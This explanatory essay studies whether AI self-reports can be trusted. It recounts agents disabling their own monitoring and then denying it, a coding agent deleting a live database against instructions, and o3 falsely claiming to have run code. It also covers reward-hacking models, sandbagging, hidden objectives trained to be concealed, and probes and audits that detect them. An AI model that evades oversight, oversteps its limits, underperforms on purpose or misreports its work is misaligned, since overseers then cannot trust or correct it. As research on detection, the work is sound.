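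Users normally see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to real use. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that trust was equal, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, where a difference would be hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. Participants may have ranked the false ones lower only because they seemed irrelevant, and an invented explanation that fit the headline well might have ranked higher.

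A more direct test would use self-reports whose accuracy researchers already know. Atkinson and colleagues compared two checkpoints, only one of which reported its preferences accurately. Researchers could show people reports from both and ask which to believe. People would probably have to guess unless they also saw the models' choices.

### Training for approval

If readers prefer confident, well-argued answers, a model that learns from their preferences may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training described earlier. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and a small DeepSeek model to write programs. Hired evaluators then had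 three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program.

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for training with one scoring network and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the trained models' arguments relied on made-up evidence that they attributed to the story.

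In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the code. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The scoring networks never received the stories. The model therefore had little chance to earn a reward by being right, but could still earn one by sounding convincing. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

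In a partial replication, researchers repeated the training for one of the three settings with full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain in the other two settings. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators are also short of time, but the original paper does not mention this. The original result is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does show that people often fail to catch wrong arguments from a model whose training rewarded persuasiveness and could not check correctness. Graders who score self-reports often cannot check correctness either.

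Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with its internal beliefs. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. They measure this indifference with

$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model internally gives to a statement being true, $y$ is 1 if its text claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims the opposite, and $r$ is the correlation between them. To get $p$, they ask the model about the statement as a multiple-choice question and read the probability of its first token. The index is near 0 if the claims follow the beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on what it believes.

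In their main experiment, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it did not, or no information either way. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

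| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, an assistant that claims the product has the feature has information to support the claim 73% of the time before training and 39% of the time after. The second figure is little better than the one third a customer could assume without asking. The customer sees the same kind of recommendation in either case.

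According to Liang and colleagues, the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. That agrees with the MASK results described earlier, in which models under pressure contradicted answers they had given in neutral conditions. The experiment is strong evidence that training can weaken the connection between what a model represents and what it writes. But it used small models and a reward that favored pleasing the customer immediately, so its figures are not estimates for current chatbots. The multiple-choice probability is also an imperfect measure of belief, since a model may respond differently to a test question than to a customer.

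Post-training can also improve self-reports, though its effect on honesty depends on what the training rewards. In the models that Terranova and colleagues tested, versions trained to follow instructions had better calibrated hedges and percentages than versions with only pretraining, although their token probabilities were less well calibrated. The hedges and percentages probably improved partly because the instruction-trained versions were better at following the request to state a confidence.

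## Deployed products: what they withhold and what case reports show

Some of the information that chatbot users never see would be unreadable to them. The activations behind "Yes, I'm fairly sure" would be a huge table of numbers that a user couldn't interpret without laboratory methods. But the company's servers also handle information that anyone could read, such as the instructions the company wrote, the model's reasoning trace and the probability of "Yes", and the company decides whether users see it.

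OpenAI's policy on showing raw reasoning, the trace as the model wrote it, differs between models. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host its open-weight models to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it, but says its own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

### Instructions from the operator

AI companies use the word "operator" for a business that builds a chatbot on their model. The operator writes a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator may use it to tell the model to avoid certain topics or promote the operator's products. If a bank's chatbot recommends a credit card "because the fees are low", the real cause may be that the bank instructed it to recommend that card, in a system prompt the customer can't see.

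Unlike most other hidden causes of a model's answers, a product's hidden instructions are in the model's context, so the model can report them. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. Some of its replies attributed this to instructions from its creators. xAI then announced that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorization. Grok's explanations were roughly right, but users couldn't confirm them until xAI's announcement.

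After that incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, and Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. Other businesses usually keep the prompts they write private. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to keep such a prompt confidential but not to deny that it exists. Asking a chatbot whether it has hidden instructions can therefore be useful, though the reliability of a "no" depends on how well the model was trained to follow that rule.

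### Summaries in place of reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of their commercial models. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe what app developers can get instead. Developers decide how much of this to show users. The companies' own chat apps have generally let users open a summary of the reasoning. The table shows the situation in late 2026, but its Google column covers only Gemini 2.5 to 3.5.

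| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning for the app | No | No | No |
| Summary for the app | On request | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | On request |
| Model's access to its reasoning from earlier turns | By default in GPT-5.6, but not in earlier models | By default in newer models, but not in older ones | If the app returns an encrypted copy or Google stores the conversation |
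| Access after a change of model | Lost if the new model is from another family or less capable | Depends on the two models | Google's servers handle compatibility |

A summary is another model's account of the trace. Anthropic uses a different model to write it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Because the summary is in the first person, readers can mistake it for the reasoning model's own words. In a sample from OpenAI, the question "What is the capital of France?" gets a six-word answer and a summary of more than 70 words. The summary describes, in the first person, considering adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, then deciding to be direct. The hidden trace may have contained that thought, or the summarizer may have embellished it, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the summary against the trace.

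Summaries can also leave out much of the reasoning. According to OpenAI, its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a problem. Developers can see the number of tokens but not the text. Mentions of planted hints appear much more often in reasoning traces than in answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses some of the best evidence of what influenced it. A summary may omit these mentions, depending on what the summarizer treats as important.

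Asking the model to write out its reasoning may not help. Anthropic warns that on several recent Claude models, asking for internal reasoning in the answer text may lead to a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". A model may still answer an ordinary "Why did you say that?", but it writes that explanation from scratch.

Agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, produce another kind of self-report. Several newer Claude models can write short progress updates between steps for the person watching. An app that displays these updates receives a summary, usually a sentence or two, such as "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." The updates become less frequent in long chains of steps, where a user may need them most. The software also keeps a record of each tool call, which doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did.

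### Reasoning that later turns leave out

When a system discards the reasoning trace after each turn, a model later asked for its reasons has to reconstruct them from the visible conversation. OpenAI discarded the trace by default for models before GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's older models also kept only the current turn's reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 returned an encrypted copy of the reasoning only when the app had given the model tools, so in a plain chat the model had no access to its earlier reasoning. A newer interface, described in another version of Google's *Gemini thinking*, stores the conversation and its encrypted reasoning on Google's servers by default.

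If the reasoning trace is kept, the model can use it when later explaining what it did, which could make its self-reports more accurate. Users can't tell whether it does, because the trace stays hidden from them. Developers could test the effect on some OpenAI models, where they can choose whether earlier reasoning remains available. They could ask the same follow-up questions under both settings, on tasks where the software records every action, and count the false accounts.

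Even a model that keeps its traces can lose part of a long session. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary and keeps the most recent ones word for word. An agent that reports on its work hours later may then rely on a summary of what it did.

### When another model takes over

The model that explains an answer may not be the one that wrote it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. An app can also pass a request to a second model after a safety filter blocks the first model, as Anthropic's guide describes. Switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 removes the earlier reasoning, while switching the other way on Anthropic's own interface keeps it.

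If the user then asks "Why did you say that?", the new model reads a reply that another model produced. It can infer a reason from the text, as a person could, but it has no access to the activations behind the reply. When it says "I", it still sounds like the same speaker. Asking which model is answering is also unreliable, because models without hidden instructions usually can't name their own version, as Variengien found.

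A company can also change the model behind a product. Willison's *22 posts tagged "o3"* quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who said in June 2025 that the company never silently changed models in its developer interface, except for "chatgpt-4o-latest", which tracked the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A track record of a model's stated confidence is therefore more likely to stay valid for a developer using a fixed version than for someone using a chat app.

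### Missing probabilities

Chat apps don't normally display token probabilities, although OpenAI and Google have offered them to developers for some models. In OpenAI's sample reply about France, the probability field is an empty list.

A user would learn less from these figures with a reasoning model. If the trace ends with "so Reno is further west", the model will give "Yes" a probability close to 1, whatever doubts came earlier. Much of the uncertainty is in which trace the model writes. Repeating the question in new conversations shows that uncertainty, because each run produces a new trace.

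Such repetition is fairly informative with recent Claude models, because apps can no longer lower the temperature, which would make the answers artificially uniform. By default, however, the sampler draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.99, so a first word with a probability of 0.995 would appear every time. Even without this cutoff, ten runs would probably not reveal the alternatives that make up the remaining 0.5%.

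### Why companies hide the reasoning, and what critics answer

Companies now say they withhold their models' reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy the abilities of its models, especially their reasoning. The copies may lack the original's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. OpenAI also cites distillation to explain why it removes earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or a less capable model. Anthropic adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption keeps out of a shared or leaked transcript.

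OpenAI gave another reason for hiding the raw trace when it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024. It wanted to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation, which requires not training the model to make the trace polite or compliant with company policy. OpenAI did not want users to see text written without that training. It also cited competitive advantage and acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

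The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that developers could no longer see how a model had interpreted a complex prompt. Until May 2025, Google showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts in its tool for developers. When it replaced them with summaries, developers complained that they could no longer find out where the model had gone wrong. Under the monitoring argument, only the company can read the trace, so outsiders also depend on what it chooses to disclose.

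The risk of distillation is a serious reason not to publish millions of raw traces, but a weaker reason to hide a record of the model's actions, such as whether it ran a program or changed a file. Some defaults also have purposes other than secrecy, since Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting summaries is that the answer starts sooner.

### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. When a tester asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a long number and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the tester pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and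 copied the results into its answer.

The testers knew these accounts were false because they had set up the conversations. An ordinary user would have seen a plausible technical report, and the excuse about copying would have made sense coming from a human programmer.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggested that discarded reasoning contributed to o3's behavior. When a tester asked how o3 had obtained its number, o3 no longer had access to its reasoning trace from the previous turn. This could explain the later excuses, but not the original claim to have run code, because o3 still had its trace when it wrote that. Even in the next turn, the conversation still contained evidence against the claim, since it showed no sign of a program being run.

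Training is another possible explanation. If graders reward right answers and can't check how the model reached them, the model isn't penalized for falsely claiming to have run a program, and the claim may make the answer look better. Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims of using code more often than its GPT models did. Reasoning training could explain this difference, but so could the discarded traces, because the GPT models had none.

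Halstead and Westover see intentional deception in o3-mini's reasoning in a similar case, where a user asks for the result of some code and insists that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that the deception could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering. They also propose other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them. If the model reasons that the task is impossible but then claims success, lack of a record can't explain the false claim. But OpenAI doesn't show o3-mini's raw reasoning, so outsiders probably have to judge the model's intent from a summary.

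### A rollback that was possible after all

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that it had done this and that it had panicked. It also wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible in this case, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

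The agent used the same frank tone to confess that it had deleted the data and to advise that a rollback would not work. The data was indeed missing, but the rollback succeeded, so the advice was wrong. The agent also said it had panicked, which no log could confirm. It may have said this because a remorseful programmer would explain such a mistake that way, and not because anything in the network corresponded to panic.

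The agent most likely gave the false advice out of ignorance. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that the company would make it search Replit's documentation. In many systems, deleting a database without a backup is irreversible, so the agent may have given an answer that is often correct elsewhere. If so, its statement was wrong but not dishonest, though Lemkin could easily have lost the data for good by believing it.

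### Many reasons for one suspension

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account. When the account returned, users asked Grok why it had been suspended. One reply cited its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Others cited a technical error or reports from users. Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

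Grok gave a definite reason to each user who asked, but the reasons varied. Users who compared the replies had in effect run the regeneration test that Shanahan and colleagues recommend, and the variation suggested that Grok was making up its answers or repeating speculation. Grok can search posts on X, where people were already guessing at the cause, so some replies may have accurately reflected those guesses.

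This case has less checkable evidence than the others. X published no log of the suspension, and Musk, who controls both X and xAI, had an interest in denying that the reason was political. One of Grok's explanations may have been right. But the suspension was a decision or fault in another system, so Grok couldn't have found the cause by examining its own activations. Without a record from X, the accurate reply would have been that it didn't know.

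### A false denial during a coding job

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had disabled its own monitoring during an internal coding job and then denied it, assuring the programmer that the monitor was still in place. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered on 6 October that the monitor had been disabled.

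This time, the available account covers some of what preceded the action. According to ABC News, the agent had considered whether to preserve the safeguard and had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. The same was true of an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol in another incident three days earlier. The Astra agent had therefore considered the matter it later misreported, which makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation than in the Replit case.

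According to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026), OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may have been overzealous in following instructions, or they may have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The company has called the first possibility "benign" over-persistence and says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

Both possibilities concern why the agents weakened the monitoring. The denial needs a separate explanation, because an agent that sincerely believed it had permission would have had no obvious reason to hide what it did. The agent may have represented the removal internally and denied it anyway, which would make the denial dishonest. The relevant steps may no longer have been in its context. Or it may have written the reassurance that normally ends a coding report without checking it against the work.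 To decide between these explanations, researchers would need the exact context in which the agent wrote the denial and, ideally, measurements of its activations at that point.

### What logs can settle

These false reports arose in ordinary use or, with o3, in response to ordinary requests from testers, without anyone planting a hint or an internal state. Records outside the model's account exposed most of them. The cases show that deployed systems can give fluent but false reports of their own actions. They also show that claims about events other software can confirm are worth checking first.

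Published cases say almost nothing about frequency, because the number that become public depends on how often people look:

$$\text{published cases} = \text{jobs} \times \text{share with a false report} \times \text{chance of discovery and publication}$$

One public case of a false report doesn't show how often agents make them. Suppose agents complete a million jobs and one false report becomes public. There may have been only one false report, or there may have been 100, of which people discovered 1%. The Korea Times also mentions several cases in which OpenAI's agents launched software with monitoring switched off, but we can't calculate a rate from these without the total number of launches. Accurate reports, which may be far more common, rarely make the news.

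Logs are not enough to establish an agent's intent. OpenAI has more complete records of its agents than any customer does, yet two weeks later it still couldn't explain their behavior. Outsiders have less information. For example, when a Claude developer shares a transcript with an investigator, the reasoning in it is encrypted, and on several recent models other accounts can't even use the encrypted reasoning as input.

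Companies can search for failures systematically instead of waiting for complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which reasoning models look through real conversations and use people's responses to identify what the assistant did wrong. This could find many cases like Lemkin's, in which the user discovered the error and complained. It would be less likely to find a false denial that the user believed, because that user's response would look normal.

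## Trials of information that users do not normally get

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find out what it was, an exercise known as an auditing game. As in the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier, the objective was to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring of replies, and the model had learned to conceal it. Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to having the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model through a programming interface, which was the closest of the four to an ordinary user's access.

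One team's failure is weak evidence, since the teams may also have differed in skill, but AI agents can play the same game many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents pooled their findings. The most useful tools were for inspecting activations and searching the training data. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so the rates may be lower for other models. Users of a commercial chatbot have neither tool. Those who run an open model can inspect its activations because they have its weights, but they often lack its training data.

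*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows why conversation was such a weak method. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents about 52 biases of scoring networks, then trained it to exploit the biases, and finally trained it to hide that it did. In one test, a user asked why the model had given a probability both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28. Before the last stage of training, the model attributed this to biases in the scoring networks. Afterwards, it called the format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Both replies sound candid, and a user who gets the second has no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

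An automated questioner almost never got the fully trained model to admit its objective, even when the researchers told the questioner what it was. However, they found a feature inside the network that was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimals or recommending films. The feature was also active on chemistry terms, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not already know the objective.

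### Which kinds of access help

*AuditBench* compares kinds of access to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The models had been trained not to admit these behaviors. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated the models and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

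| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activation changes meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | about 35% |
| Chat, plus many such texts prepared by a helper model | 58.0% |

In the chat-only condition, the agent succeeded mainly with behaviors that were visible in ordinary replies, such as flattery, because the models rarely confessed. The best method made the model continue text outside the chat format, where the training not to confess may have less effect. Anyone running an open model can do this, but chat apps don't offer it. Some behaviors also depend on who is asking. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers, so most users would never have noticed the behavior.

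Tools for inspecting or changing activations were less useful here than in the first game. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. Greater access therefore didn't always improve the audit, partly because the agent often failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.

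The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a harder game, in which searchers looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests, a behavior called sandbagging. Two of the five models did this and three were decoys. The searchers classified one model correctly using conversation and probes, and two once they could also retrain the models. Prompts designed to make a model reveal its sandbagging did not work reliably. Training on one correct example restored full performance every time, but it also improved the decoys, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

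People can sometimes catch a problem by reading a model's transcripts, if they have enough of them. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, an automated auditor exposed only one of three models trained as saboteurs. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two. A user has only their own conversations, and even official investigators may get little more. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that they could not query the main model involved.

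### Probes that detect lies

A lie-detecting probe works like the truth probe described earlier, but it is trained on the model's own honest and dishonest replies. Researchers usually get the dishonest replies by instructing the model to deceive, using only questions it answers correctly without that instruction.

Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot instructed lies from four open models that had to say whether statements were true. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a lie gets a higher score than an honest reply. With 3,000 labeled replies, detectors without access to activations averaged 0.90, and adding activations from one layer raised this to 0.98. With only 100 labeled replies and no activations, detectors still reached about 0.73, so even a small set of examples revealed some clues to the lies. Even with access to many layers, the average fell from 0.99 to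 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the training.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, covers several kinds of dishonesty. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of them to test a probe they had trained on other lies, working with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on each kind, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive.

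| What the model does | AUC, probe trained on other lies | AUC, probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pretends to be something it is not, such as a human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.13 means that the probe usually rated the honest reply as the more deceptive one. Reversing its scores would help, but only for someone who already knew which kind of lie to expect. The last column suggests that the activations contain information about each kind. But a probe trained on one kind could be using any difference between the two sets of replies, including ones unrelated to lying.

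Such tests may also mislabel some answers as lies, because a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial or may produce it by reflex. In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 reasoning models that stated a belief in their traces and denied it in their answers. One of their probes reads the activations where a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Did you lie?". Its training examples include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it.

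The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median for this probe fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on these trained models, and an older type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A judge that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the trace revealed the belief.

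Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known earlier result. A probe reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones, caught 73.2% once they fixed an error in the code. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, a chat app warning based on the corrected probe would be right only about 7% of the time, because in every 100,000 replies it would flag about 73 lies and 1,000 honest replies.

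There is evidence for a more general signal of deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe built on a Qwen model also detected deception in two other model families, and probes trained on role-play lies worked on lies in a bluffing game. But the researchers had requested both kinds of lie, and a check for the effect of prompt length gave mixed results across families. Specialized probes are not a simple solution either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe for a given type of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. A company could use these tools to choose which replies to examine more closely, but they can't certify that a particular reply is honest.

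### Flagging invented facts as they appear

A wrong statement is not always a lie, so a separate kind of probe looks for made-up details. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes on about 25,000 answers in which each entity, such as a name, is labeled as supported by evidence or not. As a model writes a long answer, the probe scores each entity from the model's activations at that point. An interface could use these scores to highlight a doubtful citation without marking the rest of the sentence. The tests included medical questions and mathematics, which were not in the training data.

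Such flags would help most with errors like the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy, because the user could look up the flagged title instead of checking everything. But a flag concerns the answer, and the model's explanation of that answer can be unfaithful without containing any invented names. Producing flags, like running lie probes, requires access to the model's activations, so users of commercial chatbots depend on the company to provide the flags.

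### A second report, rewarded for honesty

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that does not require access to the model's activations. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", a report that lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps that reward.

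Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to work even with a judge that makes mistakes. If a false denial fools the judge half the time, confessing is still the better strategy for the model as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should often happen, because a model that cheated can point to exactly how it did so.

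One test used a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In its confession for the letter, the model admitted that it had labeled the sentences but had not met the word counts.

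Word counts are easy to check, so a model could find the error by rereading the letter. The result shows that training can produce accurate reports, but not that the reports are grounded. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model has access to the activations that produced its own answer, and they ask whether it therefore confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. That comparison would test for privileged access, but they had not yet made it.

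Admitting an action is also easier than giving the reason for it. Confession training improved results on most tests but seemed to worsen them on one, in which a model deliberately answers badly because a high score would stop its release. In most of the apparent failures on that test, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the score that would stop its release. Confessions were also less reliable when the model had broken an instruction because it was genuinely confused. A monitor that read confessions was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias than one that read reasoning traces.

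A confession is itself a self-report, and without special training such reports can be very poor. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own conduct correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated harmful behavior. Those models were judging described situations, which is harder than reviewing an answer they have just written. Models can also confess falsely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a specific, sinister confession from a control model in which nobody had planted any such behavior. What it confessed to depended largely on the question. The honesty tool in *AuditBench* did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have.

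Training can make models admit much more when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. The habit carried over to hidden objectives. Li and colleagues report that questioning the trained models identified these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, compared with 0 for the untrained baseline. Their test had known answers, which real audits lack. A follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, reports that the trained models made more factual mistakes as a side effect.

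Users can ask any chatbot to list the instructions it failed to follow and can check many of the items, but asking doesn't replace the training.

### Showing users what the model has inferred about them

A chatbot may tailor an answer to a guess about the user without mentioning the guess. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that shows the model's current guesses about the user in a panel beside the chat, with a percentage for its confidence in each. Users can also change the guesses. If someone sets "Gender" to male, the chatbot rewrites its answer on that assumption, and an alert appears if the answer has changed.

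Changing an attribute in the panel lets the user run a simple experiment inside the network. If the advice changes when only the assumed gender does, the assumption affects the advice, whatever reason the chatbot gave. But the panel covers only the attributes its designers chose, and its percentages are estimates. A user who sees "male, 80%" can't tell how much that guess influenced the reply until they change it.

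*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a successor called Latent Mirror, for assistants that remember months or years of conversations. It would show the goals, preferences and emotional cues that the assistant has inferred, and trace them to parts of the user's history. It is still a proposal, and ordinary chat apps have no such panel. Some can list saved text notes about a user, but an inference can affect an answer without appearing in those notes.

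### Checks that need no special access

Asking for claims that can be checked is the best-supported way to test an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in its reader studies that giving people sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Many participants wrote that they had checked the sources, and the benefit would presumably disappear if the links were broken or worthless. Checking sources does not show how a chatbot produced its answer, because it can cite a good source that had no part in producing that answer.

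Asking a chatbot to judge its own reply works in some cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the treatment of Uyghurs. Nobody had trained these models to lie for the experiment. When asked to classify their own replies as true or false, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. But when the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its made-up court cases were real, it falsely said they were. The censored models probably did better because they had the relevant knowledge, whereas ChatGPT had no real cases to recall.

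Asking again in a fresh session prevents the model from matching its answer to its earlier reply. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and readers in the 2025 studies treated inconsistencies as a warning sign. Agreement proves much less, because a model can repeat the same falsehood. On one question about Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually gave a false account and only occasionally a true one, so a user who went with the majority would have kept the false one. This rate is not typical, since Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the model answered badly. Repetition can also expose a false report of a fixed choice, as in the number games, but an explanation that stays the same may still be a stock phrase.

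Changing one detail comes closest to testing the mechanism, because it shows whether that detail affects the answer. The hint experiments and the test with the patient's blood pressure both worked this way. But a single comparison can mislead, because a model that answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise will give different answers in 48% of pairs of runs, even if the question stays the same. Running each version several times is safer. If five runs of the original all give A and five of the altered version all give B, chance is a poor explanation, since that pattern would occur less than once in a thousand tries if the change had no effect.

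Sometimes a different task reveals more than a direct question. Cooney and colleagues trained one of their models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, it replied that it had no information. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. A user could run this test in an ordinary chat, but one feminine ending might be chance, so several translations would be better evidence. The user would also first have to suspect that gender mattered.
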